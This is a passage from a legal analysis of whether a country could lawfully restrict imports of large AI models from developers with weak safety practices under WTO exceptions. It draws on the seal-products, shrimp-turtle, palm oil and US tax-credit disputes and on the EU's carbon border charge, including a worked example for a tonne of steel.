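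The case against the rule is that the basic hazards in these disputes were in little doubt, since asbestos causes cancer and mosquitoes spread dengue. The parties mostly argued about the size of the risk and how to control it. With AI, experts also dispute whether some of the worst dangers exist at all. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets governments act provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient, but neither set of general exceptions contains such a clause.

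The importing country would probably do best to follow Brazil and set out its reasoning as a chain of claims:

- models above the threshold more often have dangerous capabilities;
- testing during training reveals some of these in time for the developer to act;
- good security makes theft less likely, and monitoring catches misbehaving agents sooner;
- the prospect of exclusion leads some developers to take these precautions.

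Officials can gather evidence for the first three from laboratory tests, security research and incident reports. The fourth is likely to be the hardest to support because it depends on the commercial decisions of a few companies, but officials cannot justify the requirements on security and monitoring without it.

### Seals and the public's moral concern

A government that relies on public morals may be able to avoid the fourth claim. In the leading case, Canada and Norway challenged an EU ban on the sale of seal products, which had exceptions that included products of hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. The EU's main defence was that its citizens objected morally to the way hunters killed seals, and in May 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. The hunters were abroad, but neither side argued about whether the public morals exception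 has a territorial limit, and the Appellate Body left that question open. The EU still failed to satisfy the chapeau because of how it had designed the exception for indigenous hunts.

Canada argued that the EU tolerated similar suffering in its own slaughterhouses and deer hunts, so seal hunting posed no special risk to European morals. The WTO Appellate Body replied that a government relying on public morals need not identify a risk at all, because scientific methods of assessing risk are of little use in assessing moral beliefs. The panel also did not have to define the exact moral standard. It was enough that the EU public had a genuine concern about right and wrong, and the EU did not have to treat every similar concern in the same way.

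The EU wanted fewer seals to die inhumanely, and it wanted to stop Europeans from taking part, as consumers, in a market for products of inhumane hunts. The WTO's *Annual Report for 2014* (2015) explains that, on the first aim, the Appellate Body accepted that a smaller market would mean fewer seals killed. The Appellate Body called the panel's basis for finding a fall in global demand "somewhat tenuous" but let the finding stand, because the data were poor and the panel had to reason qualitatively. It also said that *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* had not set a fixed minimum contribution that every measure must make to its aim.

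This part of the reasoning does not transfer easily to AI. Hunters who sell fewer skins have less reason to kill seals, but a developer that loses one market has already trained its current model and may need its next model just as much to serve its remaining customers.

The second part transfers much better. A government could say that its people think it wrong to pay companies whose carelessness puts strangers in serious danger. Refusing the model would stop its people from paying the developer, whether or not the developer improved its security. On this argument, even a small country's rule contributes to its aim.

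As an alternative, Canada and Norway also proposed admitting seal products if a certificate showed that the hunters had met welfare standards. The panel concluded that a strict scheme would be hard to enforce and could lead to more inhumane killing, while a lenient one would do little to satisfy the public. The example rule resembles the scheme that the EU rejected. This helps the importing country, which has already chosen something milder than a complete ban. But the complainant can use the panel's reasoning to argue that certificates about distant conduct are too unreliable to contribute much to the rule's aim.

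### The 2026 ruling on American tax credits

Almost any policy could be described as moral, and a recent panel report shows how a tribunal may respond to such a claim. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave American clean-energy projects a bonus tax credit if they used enough domestic steel and components. China complained, and the United States did not dispute that the bonus discriminated against imports. It defended the bonus solely on grounds of public morals, arguing that China had come to dominate the industry through unfair competition, theft of trade secrets, forced labour and coercion, all of which Americans consider wrong.

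The panel rejected this defence on 30 January 2026. Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, report that it accepted objections to theft and forced labour as public morals, but not the broader objections to unfair competition and coercion. The defence failed because the panel found that the United States had not designed the credits to protect public morals. The panel therefore did not consider necessity or the chapeau.

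One reason was what officials had said. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) recounts that the panel read statements by the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and members of the Senate, and found that they had talked about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing. None had presented the law in moral terms. In an earlier dispute over Colombian textile tariffs, a panel had given little weight to official statements made after the complaint began.

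The design of the credits also contradicted the moral argument. Projects that used Chinese steel still received the basic credit and lost only the bonus, so the panel concluded that the steel requirement "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral disapprobation". The requirement also excluded steel from allies that the United States had not accused of wrongdoing.

The example rule compares well on both points of design, because it refuses careless developers access altogether and admits careful ones from any country. The threshold of 10^26 operations is harder to justify morally, because carelessness is also wrong below it. The panel saw no rational connection between a moral aim and the percentages of domestic components that the American law required, and a complainant could say the same about the threshold. The importing country would reply that larger models endanger more people.

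The importing country's own conduct may be a bigger difficulty. China gave the panel evidence that the United States had used subsidies and executive orders to pursue dominance in energy, AI and semiconductors. The panel thought this cast doubt on whether Americans held a broad moral objection to such behaviour. Zhou (2026), in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, concludes that a government cannot adopt the kind of measure it condemns as immoral in others. An importing country that funded a domestic laboratory with poor security, or bought models from one, would be in a similar position.

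This is compatible with the seals ruling, which let the EU tolerate suffering in its own deer hunts. Canada had not directly challenged the finding that Europeans cared about seals, whereas China disputed that the alleged American moral existed. Inconsistent policies can therefore be evidence that a moral concern is not genuine, even though a government with a genuine concern may act on it unevenly.

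Legislators should first pass a domestic law against the same conduct, since the panel treated such laws as good initial evidence of a public moral. They should also explain at the time why the conduct is wrong. If they discuss only its dangers, their record will support the life and health exception better than the public morals exception. They can rely on both, as the EU did in the seals case, but a record that is mainly about building a national AI industry would damage either defence.

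The ruling is not binding. The United States appealed on 23 February to the Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States has blocked appointments, so the appeal will remain undecided. An importing country could use the same tactic if it lost. But some WTO members have agreed to settle appeals between themselves through a substitute arbitration system, and one participant could not easily use the tactic against another.

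### Could the country rely on national security?

Galbraith and Wu expect the ruling to push governments towards the security exceptions in GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV bis. These let a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances. Some concern nuclear materials and military supplies, and the broadest is a time of "war or other emergency in international relations". A country that qualifies does not have to satisfy the ordinary necessity test or the chapeau.

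The United States has long argued that each government alone decides whether the exception applies, and that panels cannot review the decision. A panel first ruled on this in April 2019. According to the Canadian Bar Association, Ukraine had complained that Russia severely restricted Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory on the way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia invoked the exception and won, but the panel rejected the view that panels cannot review such decisions.

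Under the approach in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, the panel decides for itself whether there was an emergency and whether the government acted during it. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified as an emergency. The government then has wide freedom to define its essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and cannot apply the term to any concern it likes. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a trade-law blog post, quotes the panel's last test, that the measures must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for those interests.

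This test is easy to meet, but a government can still fail it. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, and that stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers was plausibly related to Saudi security. It did not accept that refusing to prosecute a pirate television service had any plausible relation to it.

The American steel cases narrowed the exception further. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports threatened its security by weakening domestic producers. In December 2022, panels ruling on complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye held that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to war in gravity, and that worldwide overproduction of metal did not meet that standard. Later that month, a panel reached a similar result on American labelling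 rules for goods from Hong Kong. It accepted that the United States was seriously concerned about Hong Kong's autonomy, but noted that the two sides still traded and cooperated in many areas. The United States appealed these rulings as well, so they are not binding either.

Naidu reports that the United States has since been using the WTO reform talks to push for giving governments that invoke the GATT exception the sole say over whether it applies. She objects that only powerful countries could use this power, because smaller ones could not withstand the reaction.

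If the present approach lasts, the importing country could probably satisfy the later steps of the test. Protecting the population from biological weapons or attacks on the power grid is an essential security interest under any reasonable definition, and refusing models from careless developers is at least a plausible way to do it. But a private company's poor security in a friendly country is not an emergency between states. The example rule also has no end date and applies to developers everywhere, so it looks like ordinary safety regulation. The clause on military supplies might cover a rule about models sold to armed forces, but not one about chatbots for households.

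The argument that an emergency existed would be much stronger if a hostile government used AI agents to attack the importing country's infrastructure, or if rivalry over AI brought countries close to armed conflict. Even then, the example rule would be a strange response, because it would still admit a developer controlled by the hostile government if its safety records were in order. A separate rule based on who controls the developer would be easier to defend as a security measure.

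## Applying the rule without arbitrary discrimination: the shrimp and palm oil cases

A rule that serves a listed aim can still fail under the chapeau, which concerns how a government applies the rule. Brazil's tyre ban failed there because Brazil had exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, for reasons unrelated to waste. The EU's seal ban failed partly because its exception for indigenous hunts mostly helped Inuit in Greenland, and the EU had done little to help Inuit in Canada use it. An AI regulator that exempted developers from allied countries would risk failing for the same reason as Brazil.

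The shrimp and palm oil disputes are even more useful to someone drafting an AI rule. Both concerned harm done abroad in making a product, and in both the tribunal accepted the trade measure's aim but objected to how the government administered it.

### The American ban on shrimp

Shrimp trawlers also catch sea turtles, which can drown in the nets. A turtle excluder device (TED) is a grid with an escape hatch that lets turtles out of the net and keeps most of the shrimp in. In 1987 the US government required American trawlers to use TEDs, or to tow their nets for shorter periods, in areas where trawling killed many turtles.

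Two years later Congress extended the policy to imports. According to the Appellate Body's 1998 GATT ruling, a law called Section 609 banned shrimp caught with equipment that could harm sea turtles, unless the US government had certified the country of origin. A country could be certified if its fishing posed no danger to turtles, for instance because its crews used only traditional small-scale methods. Otherwise it had to show that it regulated its trawlers much as the United States did, and that they caught turtles at a rate comparable to US trawlers.

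At first, officials applied the ban only to 14 countries in and around the Caribbean, and gave them three years to adapt. Environmental groups sued, and in December 1995 a US trade court ordered the government to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996. Officials tried to soften the effect by admitting shrimp from uncertified countries if the exporter declared that the boat had used a TED. In October 1996 the same court ruled that the statute did not allow this. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand went to the WTO the same day, according to Howse.

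The United States did not contest that its ban breached Article XI, and relied on the general exceptions. In May 1998 the panel held that the exceptions could not cover a ban of this kind. It reasoned that if every government could make market access depend on the exporter's policies, an exporting country might face conflicting demands and be unable to satisfy them all.

### Why the ban fitted an exception

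The Appellate Body reversed the panel in October 1998. It observed that measures under the exceptions commonly make market access depend on whether exporting countries follow a policy chosen by the importer, and that most of the exceptions would be useless if this disqualified a measure. Malaysia later dismissed this passage as a side remark, but the Appellate Body replied in its 2001 GATT ruling that the principle had been central to its decision. After these two rulings, an importing country can make market access depend on foreign conduct, and the remaining argument is about which conditions it sets and how officials apply them.

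The United States had relied mainly on Article XX(g), the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources. The complainants argued that "exhaustible" meant resources such as minerals, because animals reproduce. The Appellate Body disagreed, since people can fish or hunt a species to extinction. It read the words, which were more than 50 years old, in light of present environmental concerns. It also found a close connection between requiring TEDs and saving turtles, and noted that the United States restricted its own trawlers too.

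The first tuna panel had confined the exceptions to animals and resources within the importer's jurisdiction. In paragraph 133 of the 1998 GATT ruling, the Appellate Body noted that sea turtles migrate and that all the species covered by Section 609 occur at times in American waters, though not every population visits them. It declined to decide whether Article XX(g) has a territorial limit, and held only that the turtles in this case had a "sufficient nexus" (a close enough link) with the United States.

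### What officials did wrong

The ban still failed under the chapeau. The United States had argued that treating countries differently is justifiable whenever it follows from the measure's aim. The Appellate Body rejected this because, by the time it reaches the chapeau, a tribunal has already examined the aim under the specific exception. The chapeau is meant to stop governments from abusing the exceptions, and a tribunal applying it must balance one country's right to use an exception against the trade rights of the others.

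The most obvious fault was rigidity. Section 609 required a "comparable" programme, which seemed to leave room for judgement, but in practice officials checked whether a country required TEDs and ignored almost everything else it did to protect turtles. The Appellate Body thought that a government could reasonably impose a single standard on its own citizens, but that it could not use an embargo to make other governments adopt essentially the same programme without considering whether their conditions differed.

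Officials also turned away shrimp caught with TEDs, the same devices the United States required at home, if the boats had fished in the waters of an uncertified country. Excluding this shrimp was hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and it suggested to the Appellate Body that the United States was more interested in changing other governments' laws.

The United States also negotiated unevenly. Section 609 required the secretary of state to start negotiations as soon as possible with all the governments concerned. The United States concluded a convention with countries in the Americas in 1996, but proposed nothing to the four complainants until after the worldwide ban had begun. The convention showed that a cooperative solution was available, which made the neglect of other countries harder to defend.

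The Caribbean countries had also received three years to adapt and considerable help with the technology, while the complainants got about four months and much less help. The United States blamed its trade court for the short deadline. The Appellate Body replied that a country is responsible for everything its government does, including its courts' decisions.

The last fault was procedural. A country that applied for a certificate had no formal opportunity to answer arguments against it. If officials refused, they did not notify the country or give reasons, and the country could not appeal. The Appellate Body called the process "singularly informal and casual" and held that it denied applicants basic fairness.

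Each of these faults has an equivalent in AI regulation. Officials might accept only the testing method that domestic laboratories use, give friendly governments more warning than others, or reject a developer's evidence without explaining what was missing. A lawyer reviewing the text of the rule could miss these faults because they need not appear there.

### What had changed by 2001

In July 1999 the State Department issued new guidelines for applying Section 609, leaving the statute unchanged and the import ban in force. A country could obtain a certificate without requiring TEDs if it showed that its own programme was "comparable in effectiveness". Officials had to take full account of differences in fishing conditions and of other protective measures, such as guarding nesting beaches. If a country seemed unlikely to qualify, they had to explain why, suggest what it could do and consider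 any further information. They also resumed admitting shrimp caught by boats using TEDs in uncertified countries.

The United States had meanwhile begun serious talks with governments around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia. In October 1998 it sent them a paper on what a regional agreement might contain, and the following year it took part in meetings in Sabah and Perth. Negotiations in Kuantan, Malaysia, produced a memorandum of understanding in July 2000, though the governments still had to finish its conservation plan.

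Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. In its 2001 GATT ruling, the Appellate Body answered that this would give every country in the negotiations a veto over the American measure. The United States had to devote comparable resources and energy to negotiating with the different groups of exporters, but it did not have to reach an agreement with all of them.

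Malaysia also objected that the guidelines did not address its particular conditions. Its trawlers caught turtles while fishing for fish, not shrimp. The Appellate Body held that a rule must be flexible enough to take account of conditions in any exporting country, but its text need not anticipate each country's conditions. Malaysia had never applied for a certificate, so nobody could know whether officials would have treated it fairly. The Appellate Body upheld the ban for as long as certain requirements were met, in particular continued good-faith efforts to reach an agreement.

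How far the chapeau requires negotiation is disputed. Howse reads the 1998 ruling narrowly, as faulting the United States for negotiating with some exporters and neglecting others. On his reading, a country that negotiated with nobody would not have breached the chapeau on that ground. He even suggests that negotiation may be irrelevant if the scheme is flexible enough. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the 2001 ruling, which covers the American efforts at length and makes their continuation a condition. But he is right that the Appellate Body was comparing efforts, and that Section 609's instruction to negotiate counted against the United States.

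A cautious official should therefore offer talks to every government whose exporters the rule will affect. For the example rule, these are the home countries of the large AI developers and of the carmakers that install their models. The talks do not have to succeed. If the United States or China refuses to discuss how its developers train models, the importing country can still apply the rule, provided that it made a real attempt to negotiate with both.

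### Do such bans coerce poorer exporters?

All four complainants in the shrimp case were developing countries. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, whom Howse quotes, was "astounded" by the 1998 ruling. He thought the judges had responded to pressure from environmental groups in rich countries and made law that harmed poorer ones.

Howse replies that the old restriction on such measures came only from the two tuna reports, and that the Appellate Body had no power to add limits that governments had not agreed to. States are also free to restrict imports unless they have promised otherwise, so he thinks a cautious court would have reached the same result. He adds that a rule against acting alone could make cooperation less likely, because a government that benefits from the status quo could hold out in negotiations without risk.

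These are good answers to the charge that the judges exceeded their powers, but they do not show that poorer countries are better off. Howse's point about the chapeau comes closer. Under the revised guidelines, an exporting country could propose methods suited to its own waters, and officials had to consider them and explain any refusal. But the importer still chose the goal, and a country's ability to do that depends on the size of its market. Howse acknowledges that an exporting country may accept the lost sales and leave its policy unchanged. Its exporters then lose income, and the animals are no safer.

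With AI, the direct burden would fall mostly on a few very large companies, because the example rule exempts models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the rule could also affect poorer countries indirectly. Suppose an Indian company adapts a large open-weight model from abroad and sells a translation service built on it. Under the example rule, the company's market access depends on proof that only the original developer can supply, and that developer may have no reason to help. The importing country could reduce the problem by giving such companies more time and publishing a list of models that have already qualified.

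### The EU's limits on palm oil fuel

EU law promotes renewable energy in transport, including fuel made from crops. If a refinery buys palm oil from an existing plantation to make fuel, the food companies that used to buy that oil need another supplier, and someone may clear forest far from the plantation to provide it. The EU calls this indirect land-use change, and it can release a lot of carbon.

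An inspector who visits the plantation cannot see this harm, because it happens elsewhere. The EU therefore judged whole crops by how much of their recent expansion was on land that stores a lot of carbon. It classed palm oil as high-risk, capped the amount of palm oil fuel that could count towards its renewable energy targets, and planned to phase it out. Producers could avoid the cap by getting their own palm oil certified as low-risk. A general limit of 7% also applied to all fuel from food and feed crops.

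Malaysia and Indonesia, both major producers, complained separately. Eco-Business' *In landmark deforestation case, WTO finds EU discriminated against palm oil* describes the Malaysian decision as the WTO's first on trade matters related to deforestation and carbon emissions. In 2024, a majority of the panel in that case accepted most of the EU's policy. The panel found that the cap and phase-out related to conserving natural resources and were necessary to protect life or health. Malaysia also failed to show that these measures restricted trade more than necessary, or that they were an import restriction under Article XI. The last finding will reassure those worried about the old tuna rulings, because the panel assessed a rule about distant land use under national treatment.

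But palm oil fuel was "like" the fuels made from other crops, and the EU treated it worse, so the EU had to satisfy the chapeau. It failed for two reasons. It had not reviewed its data on crop expansion in time, so it was still classing palm oil as high-risk on the basis of old figures. The low-risk certificate was meant to offer a way out of that classification, but its criteria and procedure lacked what producers needed to get palm oil fuel certified.

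The panel found separate breaches of the TBT Agreement because the EU had not notified other members of the drafts or given a proper opportunity to comment. The EU could easily have avoided these breaches. Publishing a draft early may also let a regulator learn from exporters that a certificate will not work while there is still time to fix it.

A related French tax measure favoured fuels from rapeseed and soybean and excluded palm oil fuel. It failed for similar reasons, except that in this case the EU had not shown that palm oil fuel could be certified as low-risk at all. If an importing country bans unproven models under one law and taxes them or refuses to buy them under another, it should ensure that a developer that qualifies under one law qualifies under all of them.

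One panelist in the Malaysian case dissented, concluding that the cap and phase-out did not have an exclusively legitimate objective, discriminated unjustifiably and were a disguised restriction on trade. The majority's approach allowed the EU to keep its policy if it updated the data and fixed the certificate. Better administration would not have satisfied the dissenter, who objected to the purpose of the measure.

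The panel in Indonesia's case reported in January 2025. Its report, the WTO's *European Union* (2025), describes eight alternatives that Indonesia suggested, including a label for motorists, money and technical help to preserve forests, and taxes on meat and dairy products. A country that exports AI could propose similar things, such as a label for users or help with building secure data centres.

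Press accounts of the Indonesian result differ. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia seeks suspension of concessions against EU in palm oil dispute* (2026) reports that the panel largely upheld the EU's restrictions, whereas Palm Oil Magazine's *Indonesia Presses EU to Honor WTO Decision on Palm Oil Trade Dispute* (2026) stresses the panel's conclusion that the EU had discriminated against Indonesian fuel. Both can be right, because a panel can accept a government's aim and still rule against the way the government pursued it.

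### The EU's unfinished repair

The remaining task of updating the figures and making the certificate work has taken more than two years so far, though it looked modest. WTO members adopted the Malaysian ruling on 26 April 2024, and the two sides agreed that the EU would comply by 1 January 2026, according to an EU status report published by the WTO Center. The EU missed that deadline and the 24 February 2026 deadline in the Indonesian case.

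In March Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate. World Trade Scanner puts the request at between $2.8 billion and $5.6 billion a year, covering goods, services or intellectual property. The EU objected to the amount and sent the matter to arbitration, which bars Indonesia from retaliating during the arbitration. The EU also regretted that Indonesia had gone ahead even though the EU had offered an agreement on the order of the next steps (*EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, 2026).

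The European Commission adopted amendments to its regulation on 10 April, but the European Parliament used its right to object on 8 July. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) records that the amendments would therefore not take effect by early September as planned, and that the EU was considering how to proceed. The objection is unlikely to help the EU at the WTO, because the Appellate Body held in the shrimp case that a country is responsible for what its judges do, and the same presumably applies to its parliament.

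In the shrimp case, the State Department could correct most of the faults by rewriting its own guidelines, without asking Congress to change the law, whereas in the palm oil case the Commission needed the Parliament's acquiescence even to update its data and its certificate. Someone drafting an AI rule should put the aim and the basic duties in the statute, and let the regulator adjust thresholds, accepted tests and application procedures. Legislators may dislike giving up that control, but an AI threshold will probably go out of date much faster than figures on farmland.

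### Is AI risk a closer link than migrating turtles?

If the exceptions have a territorial limit, an importing country must show some link between itself and what it is protecting. The strength of that link depends on which danger the rule addresses.

When a foreign model helps a user in the importing country build a weapon, the victims may be in the same country. The link to the importing country is then much closer than it was for the turtles in the shrimp case, because the government is protecting people in its own territory. Like a rule on how a foreign factory sterilises bandages, a rule on how the developer tested its model concerns conduct abroad but protects people in the importing country.

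Stolen weights and escaped agents are more like the turtles, since they can cross borders without being imported. The 2026 incidents showed that a model being tested in one place can get into computers elsewhere. In one respect, the link to the regulating country is again stronger than in the shrimp case. The United States wanted to protect animals that spent part of their lives in its waters, whereas an escaped agent that disables a domestic hospital's network harms the hospital directly.

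The link is weaker in another respect, because biologists knew that the turtle species occurred in American waters, while a government worried about a careless laboratory can only say that an accident there might reach its territory. A tribunal would want some reason to think so. Evidence that agents had already attacked computers in the importing country, or that criminals had used stolen models there, would help a good deal. A general claim that the internet connects everyone would be less convincing, since it would give every country a link to almost any digital activity anywhere.

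The palm oil cases may offer a better comparison than the shrimp case. Unlike the migratory turtles, the cleared forests lie entirely outside the EU. The WTO panel nevertheless accepted that the EU could act under the exceptions against emissions from land-use change, which affect the climate everywhere. A government could similarly argue that a dangerous AI system in one country endangers people in every country. But scientists can measure the carbon that a cleared forest releases, and the effect of that carbon on the climate does not depend on chance in the way that an AI accident does.

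Howse doubts that a territorial link is needed. He argues that the link is meant to catch governments that use a foreign problem as a pretext, and that Article XX(g) already does this by requiring matching restrictions at home. The exceptions for life, health and public morals contain no such requirement, so his textual argument does not directly apply to them, but the reasoning behind it does. An importing country that holds its own developers to the same precautions has good evidence that it is not inventing reasons to keep foreigners out.

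If poor safety at a foreign laboratory endangered only its own staff, say because of faulty electrical equipment, the danger would have no link to the importing country on any of these views. That country would have to rely on its public's moral objections, and the seals ruling did not settle the territorial limits of the public morals exception.

### A checklist for an AI rule

The table applies the main lessons of the two disputes to the example rule and to the proposal by Trager and colleagues, under which countries certified by an international body would refuse imports from uncertified countries.

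| What the tribunals looked for | Example rule as written | Trager and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of other methods that protect equally well | Doubtful. It insists on testing during training. | Depends on whether the international standards prescribe methods or results. |
| Admission of careful producers from uncertified countries | Yes. It judges each developer. | No. It excludes their goods because of where they come from. |
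| Regular review of the data behind any threshold | No. The figure of 10^26 is fixed. | Needs a review procedure, and access to facts that leading countries may withhold. |
| A certificate that producers can obtain in practice | Unknown. It does not specify what counts as proof. | Better for countries, which could ask the new body to monitor developers for them. |
| Comparable efforts to negotiate with all exporters | No. The country acts alone. | Yes, if every country can join the talks on similar terms. |
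| Early notice of the draft and a chance to comment | Not provided for. | Each member would still have to do this for its own import law. |
| A hearing, written reasons and an appeal | Not provided for. | Needed for both the country's certificate and any refusal at the border. |
| Similar deadlines and help for everyone | Not provided for. | Founding members should not get much longer to adapt than later ones. |

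The second row shows the most serious problem for the proposal by Trager and colleagues. A developer in an uncertified country could take every precaution in the standards and still lose market access, just as boats with TEDs did. Howse disagrees that this always makes a ban unlawful. He points out that the Appellate Body never made shipment-by-shipment certification a separate requirement, and that it accepts in principle bans based on a country's policies. He reads the exclusion of TED-caught shrimp as evidence of a wider inflexibility.

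Even if he is right, the gap would be a needless risk. The new organisation, or the importing country itself, could assess individual developers whose governments had not joined. This would weaken the pressure on those governments to join, and creating that pressure is one of the proposal's purposes. But a tribunal would probably notice if the members were maintaining it at the expense of safety.

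The example rule has other gaps, most of them easy to close. It could admit a developer that shows its precautions are comparable in effectiveness to the listed ones, including through thorough tests after training. It could accept evidence the developer has already given to a competent regulator elsewhere, such as the EU's AI Office. The regulator could review the threshold every six months and publish the evidence for keeping or changing it. A developer could receive a draft decision, reply to it, and challenge a refusal in court.

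"Comparable in effectiveness" will be the hardest of these to apply. American officials could compare the rates at which trawlers caught turtles, but AI regulators have no such figures, so two reasonable officials might disagree about whether continuous monitoring by software is as good as review by staff. The importing country can reduce such disagreements by publishing worked examples of what it has accepted and refused, with trade secrets removed. It should also apply those examples to the domestic developer, because a foreign company whose application fails will first check whether the domestic developer was treated better.

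## What the EU carbon border charge shows about judging production abroad

The EU has worked out figures for the carbon emissions of foreign production, while AI regulators lack comparable figures for safety. The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) charges for the greenhouse gases released in making certain imports. Steel from a clean mill can be identical to steel from a dirty one, so CBAM is largely a non-product-related PPM measure, and it depends on facts about factories outside the EU's jurisdiction.

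### How the charge works

Under the EU's emissions trading system, heavy industry needs an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. A company could avoid the cost of these allowances by producing abroad and exporting to the EU, which would move the emissions without reducing them. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* describes preventing this "carbon leakage" as the main way CBAM serves the EU's climate goals.

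The charging phase began on 1 January 2026, after more than two years in which importers only had to report emissions. According to Balkan Green Energy News (2026), CBAM covers aluminium, cement, electricity, iron and steel, hydrogen and fertilisers. Importers of these goods must become "authorised declarants". For most of the goods, importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes a year are exempt.

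The importer must declare the product's "embedded emissions", the gases released in making it. According to the National Law Review, foreign producers calculate these for each plant and attribute them to particular production processes, using a method close to the one for European plants. If a product contains another covered good, the emissions from making that input count too. For steel, the calculation currently includes only direct emissions, so it leaves out those of the power station that supplies the mill.

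An independent verification firm approved by a national accreditation body then checks the producer's figures. The firm normally has to visit the plant. The EU therefore does not need its own inspectors in foreign steelworks.

If verified data are missing, the importer can use default values, which vary by product and country of origin. For most goods, these include a 10% mark-up in 2026, rising to 30% by 2028. The importer can also combine the two, for example by using verified data for the mill and default values for its raw materials. Bloomberg Tax's *EU Releases Default Emission Figures for Carbon Levy on Imports* (2025) reports that the Commission released thousands of default values on 31 December 2025, a day before they were needed.

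The importer can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. It also gets a deduction because the EU still gives European producers many of their allowances for free, so charging imports in full would favour European goods. This second deduction is 97.5% of a benchmark for each product in 2026 and, under current law, falls to zero by 2034 as European producers lose their free allowances.

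That timetable may change. *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), published by the campaign group Sandbag, reports that the Commission and the member of the European Parliament leading on the reform have both proposed increasing free allocation. If free allocation increases, the importers' deduction would presumably have to increase too, since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (European Commission, 2025) states that the combination of free allowances and CBAM should never favour EU goods.

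Importers pay by buying certificates, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, reports that sales start on 1 February 2027 and that importers must hand over certificates for their 2026 imports by 30 September 2027. No importer has paid yet, but they have been building up debts since January 2026.

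### The charge on a tonne of steel

Suppose an importer brought a tonne of hot-rolled coil from a foreign blast furnace into the EU in August 2026. The certificate price for that quarter was €82.32 (Crane, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, 2026). The price follows the auction price of EU allowances and was €75.36 in the first quarter (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*, 2026). The benchmark for this type of coil is 1.370 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel.

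Assume that the mill's verified emissions are 2.0 tonnes and that the default value for its country is 2.5 tonnes before the mark-up. Both figures are invented, but the price, benchmark and percentages are real. The calculation is:

charge = (embedded emissions − 0.975 × 1.370) × €82.32

| | Verified data | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded emissions (tonnes) | 2.000 | 2.5 × 1.10 = 2.750 |
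| Deduction for free allowances (tonnes) | 1.336 | 1.336 |
| Emissions to pay for (tonnes) | 0.664 | 1.414 |
| Charge | €54.68 | €116.42 |

The calculation assumes no reduction from the official formula's correction factor, which can lower free allowances across all industries. It also assumes that when a producer with verified data adds up the separate benchmarks for each stage of production, the total is the same 1.370.

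The default value is only 37.5% higher than the verified emissions, but it more than doubles the charge because the deduction stays the same. This gives the mill a strong reason to supply data. A mill that emitted 3 tonnes would have the opposite incentive, since the charge would be lower if it withheld its data and the importer used the default. The mark-up reduces this problem but does not remove it.

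If the importer proved that the mill had already paid €15 in carbon tax on this tonne, the charge would fall to about €40. Such deductions could matter a great deal to Türkiye, which *AB karbon faturasını artırdı* (Oral, 2026) ranks second by tonnage among exporters of covered goods to the EU. Crane lists Türkiye's own emissions trading system among the factors that will determine what its exporters really pay.

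### Internal charge or border duty?

Whether CBAM complies with WTO law depends largely on whether it is a customs duty or an internal charge. Under GATT Article II, countries have promised not to raise customs duties above set maximums, and the EU's maximum for most steel is zero. If CBAM is a customs duty, it breaches that promise however fairly the EU calculates it. If it is an internal charge that the EU collects from importers, the main test is national treatment under Article III.

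In 2008, in a dispute over Chinese charges on car parts, the Appellate Body held that this distinction depends on what triggers the obligation to pay. A charge is a customs duty if importation triggers it, and an internal charge if something that happens inside the country does, such as a sale. This makes it harder for the EU to argue that CBAM is an internal charge, because an importer owes CBAM certificates as a result of importing the goods.

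The EU can reply that Article II allows a charge at the border if it is equivalent to an internal tax on like domestic products. But it is unclear whether European steelmakers pay a tax on steel. They need allowances for their emissions, and this cost may resemble payroll taxes, which a 1970 GATT working party gave as an example of taxes that governments cannot adjust for at the border. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that emissions trading for airlines was not a tax or charge on fuel, partly because the market sets the price of allowances. The EU might do better to rely on the note to Article III and argue that emissions trading is an internal regulation, which CBAM enforces against imports.

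Under national treatment, a complainant would compare a high-carbon import with a low-carbon European product and argue that the two are like products because buyers can use them the same way. The EU would answer that a high-carbon European product bears the same carbon price, so imports as a group fare no worse. That answer is stronger if CBAM counts as a regulation than if it counts as a tax, because a tax on an import is a breach if it exceeds the tax on a like domestic product even slightly.

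Some differences in how the EU treats importers and European producers are harder to explain. A steelmaker in Germany can sell spare allowances on the market, whereas an importer can only ask the Commission to buy back spare certificates, within limits and by a deadline. An importer can also be charged for the average emissions of the country where the goods were made, which does not happen to the German steelmaker.

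Two older disputes suggest how a panel might treat the default values. In 1987 a GATT panel examined an American tax on imported chemicals that charged importers 5% of a product's value if they did not report what had gone into it. The panel thought that such a penalty could breach national treatment, but it found no breach at that point because American officials had the power to replace the penalty with a rate based on the predominant production method. In 1996 the United States lost a case over petrol standards because it let domestic refiners use their own data while holding foreign refiners to a default. CBAM lets foreign producers use their own data, which makes it easier to defend, but a 30% mark-up on the default values may look more like a penalty than an estimate.

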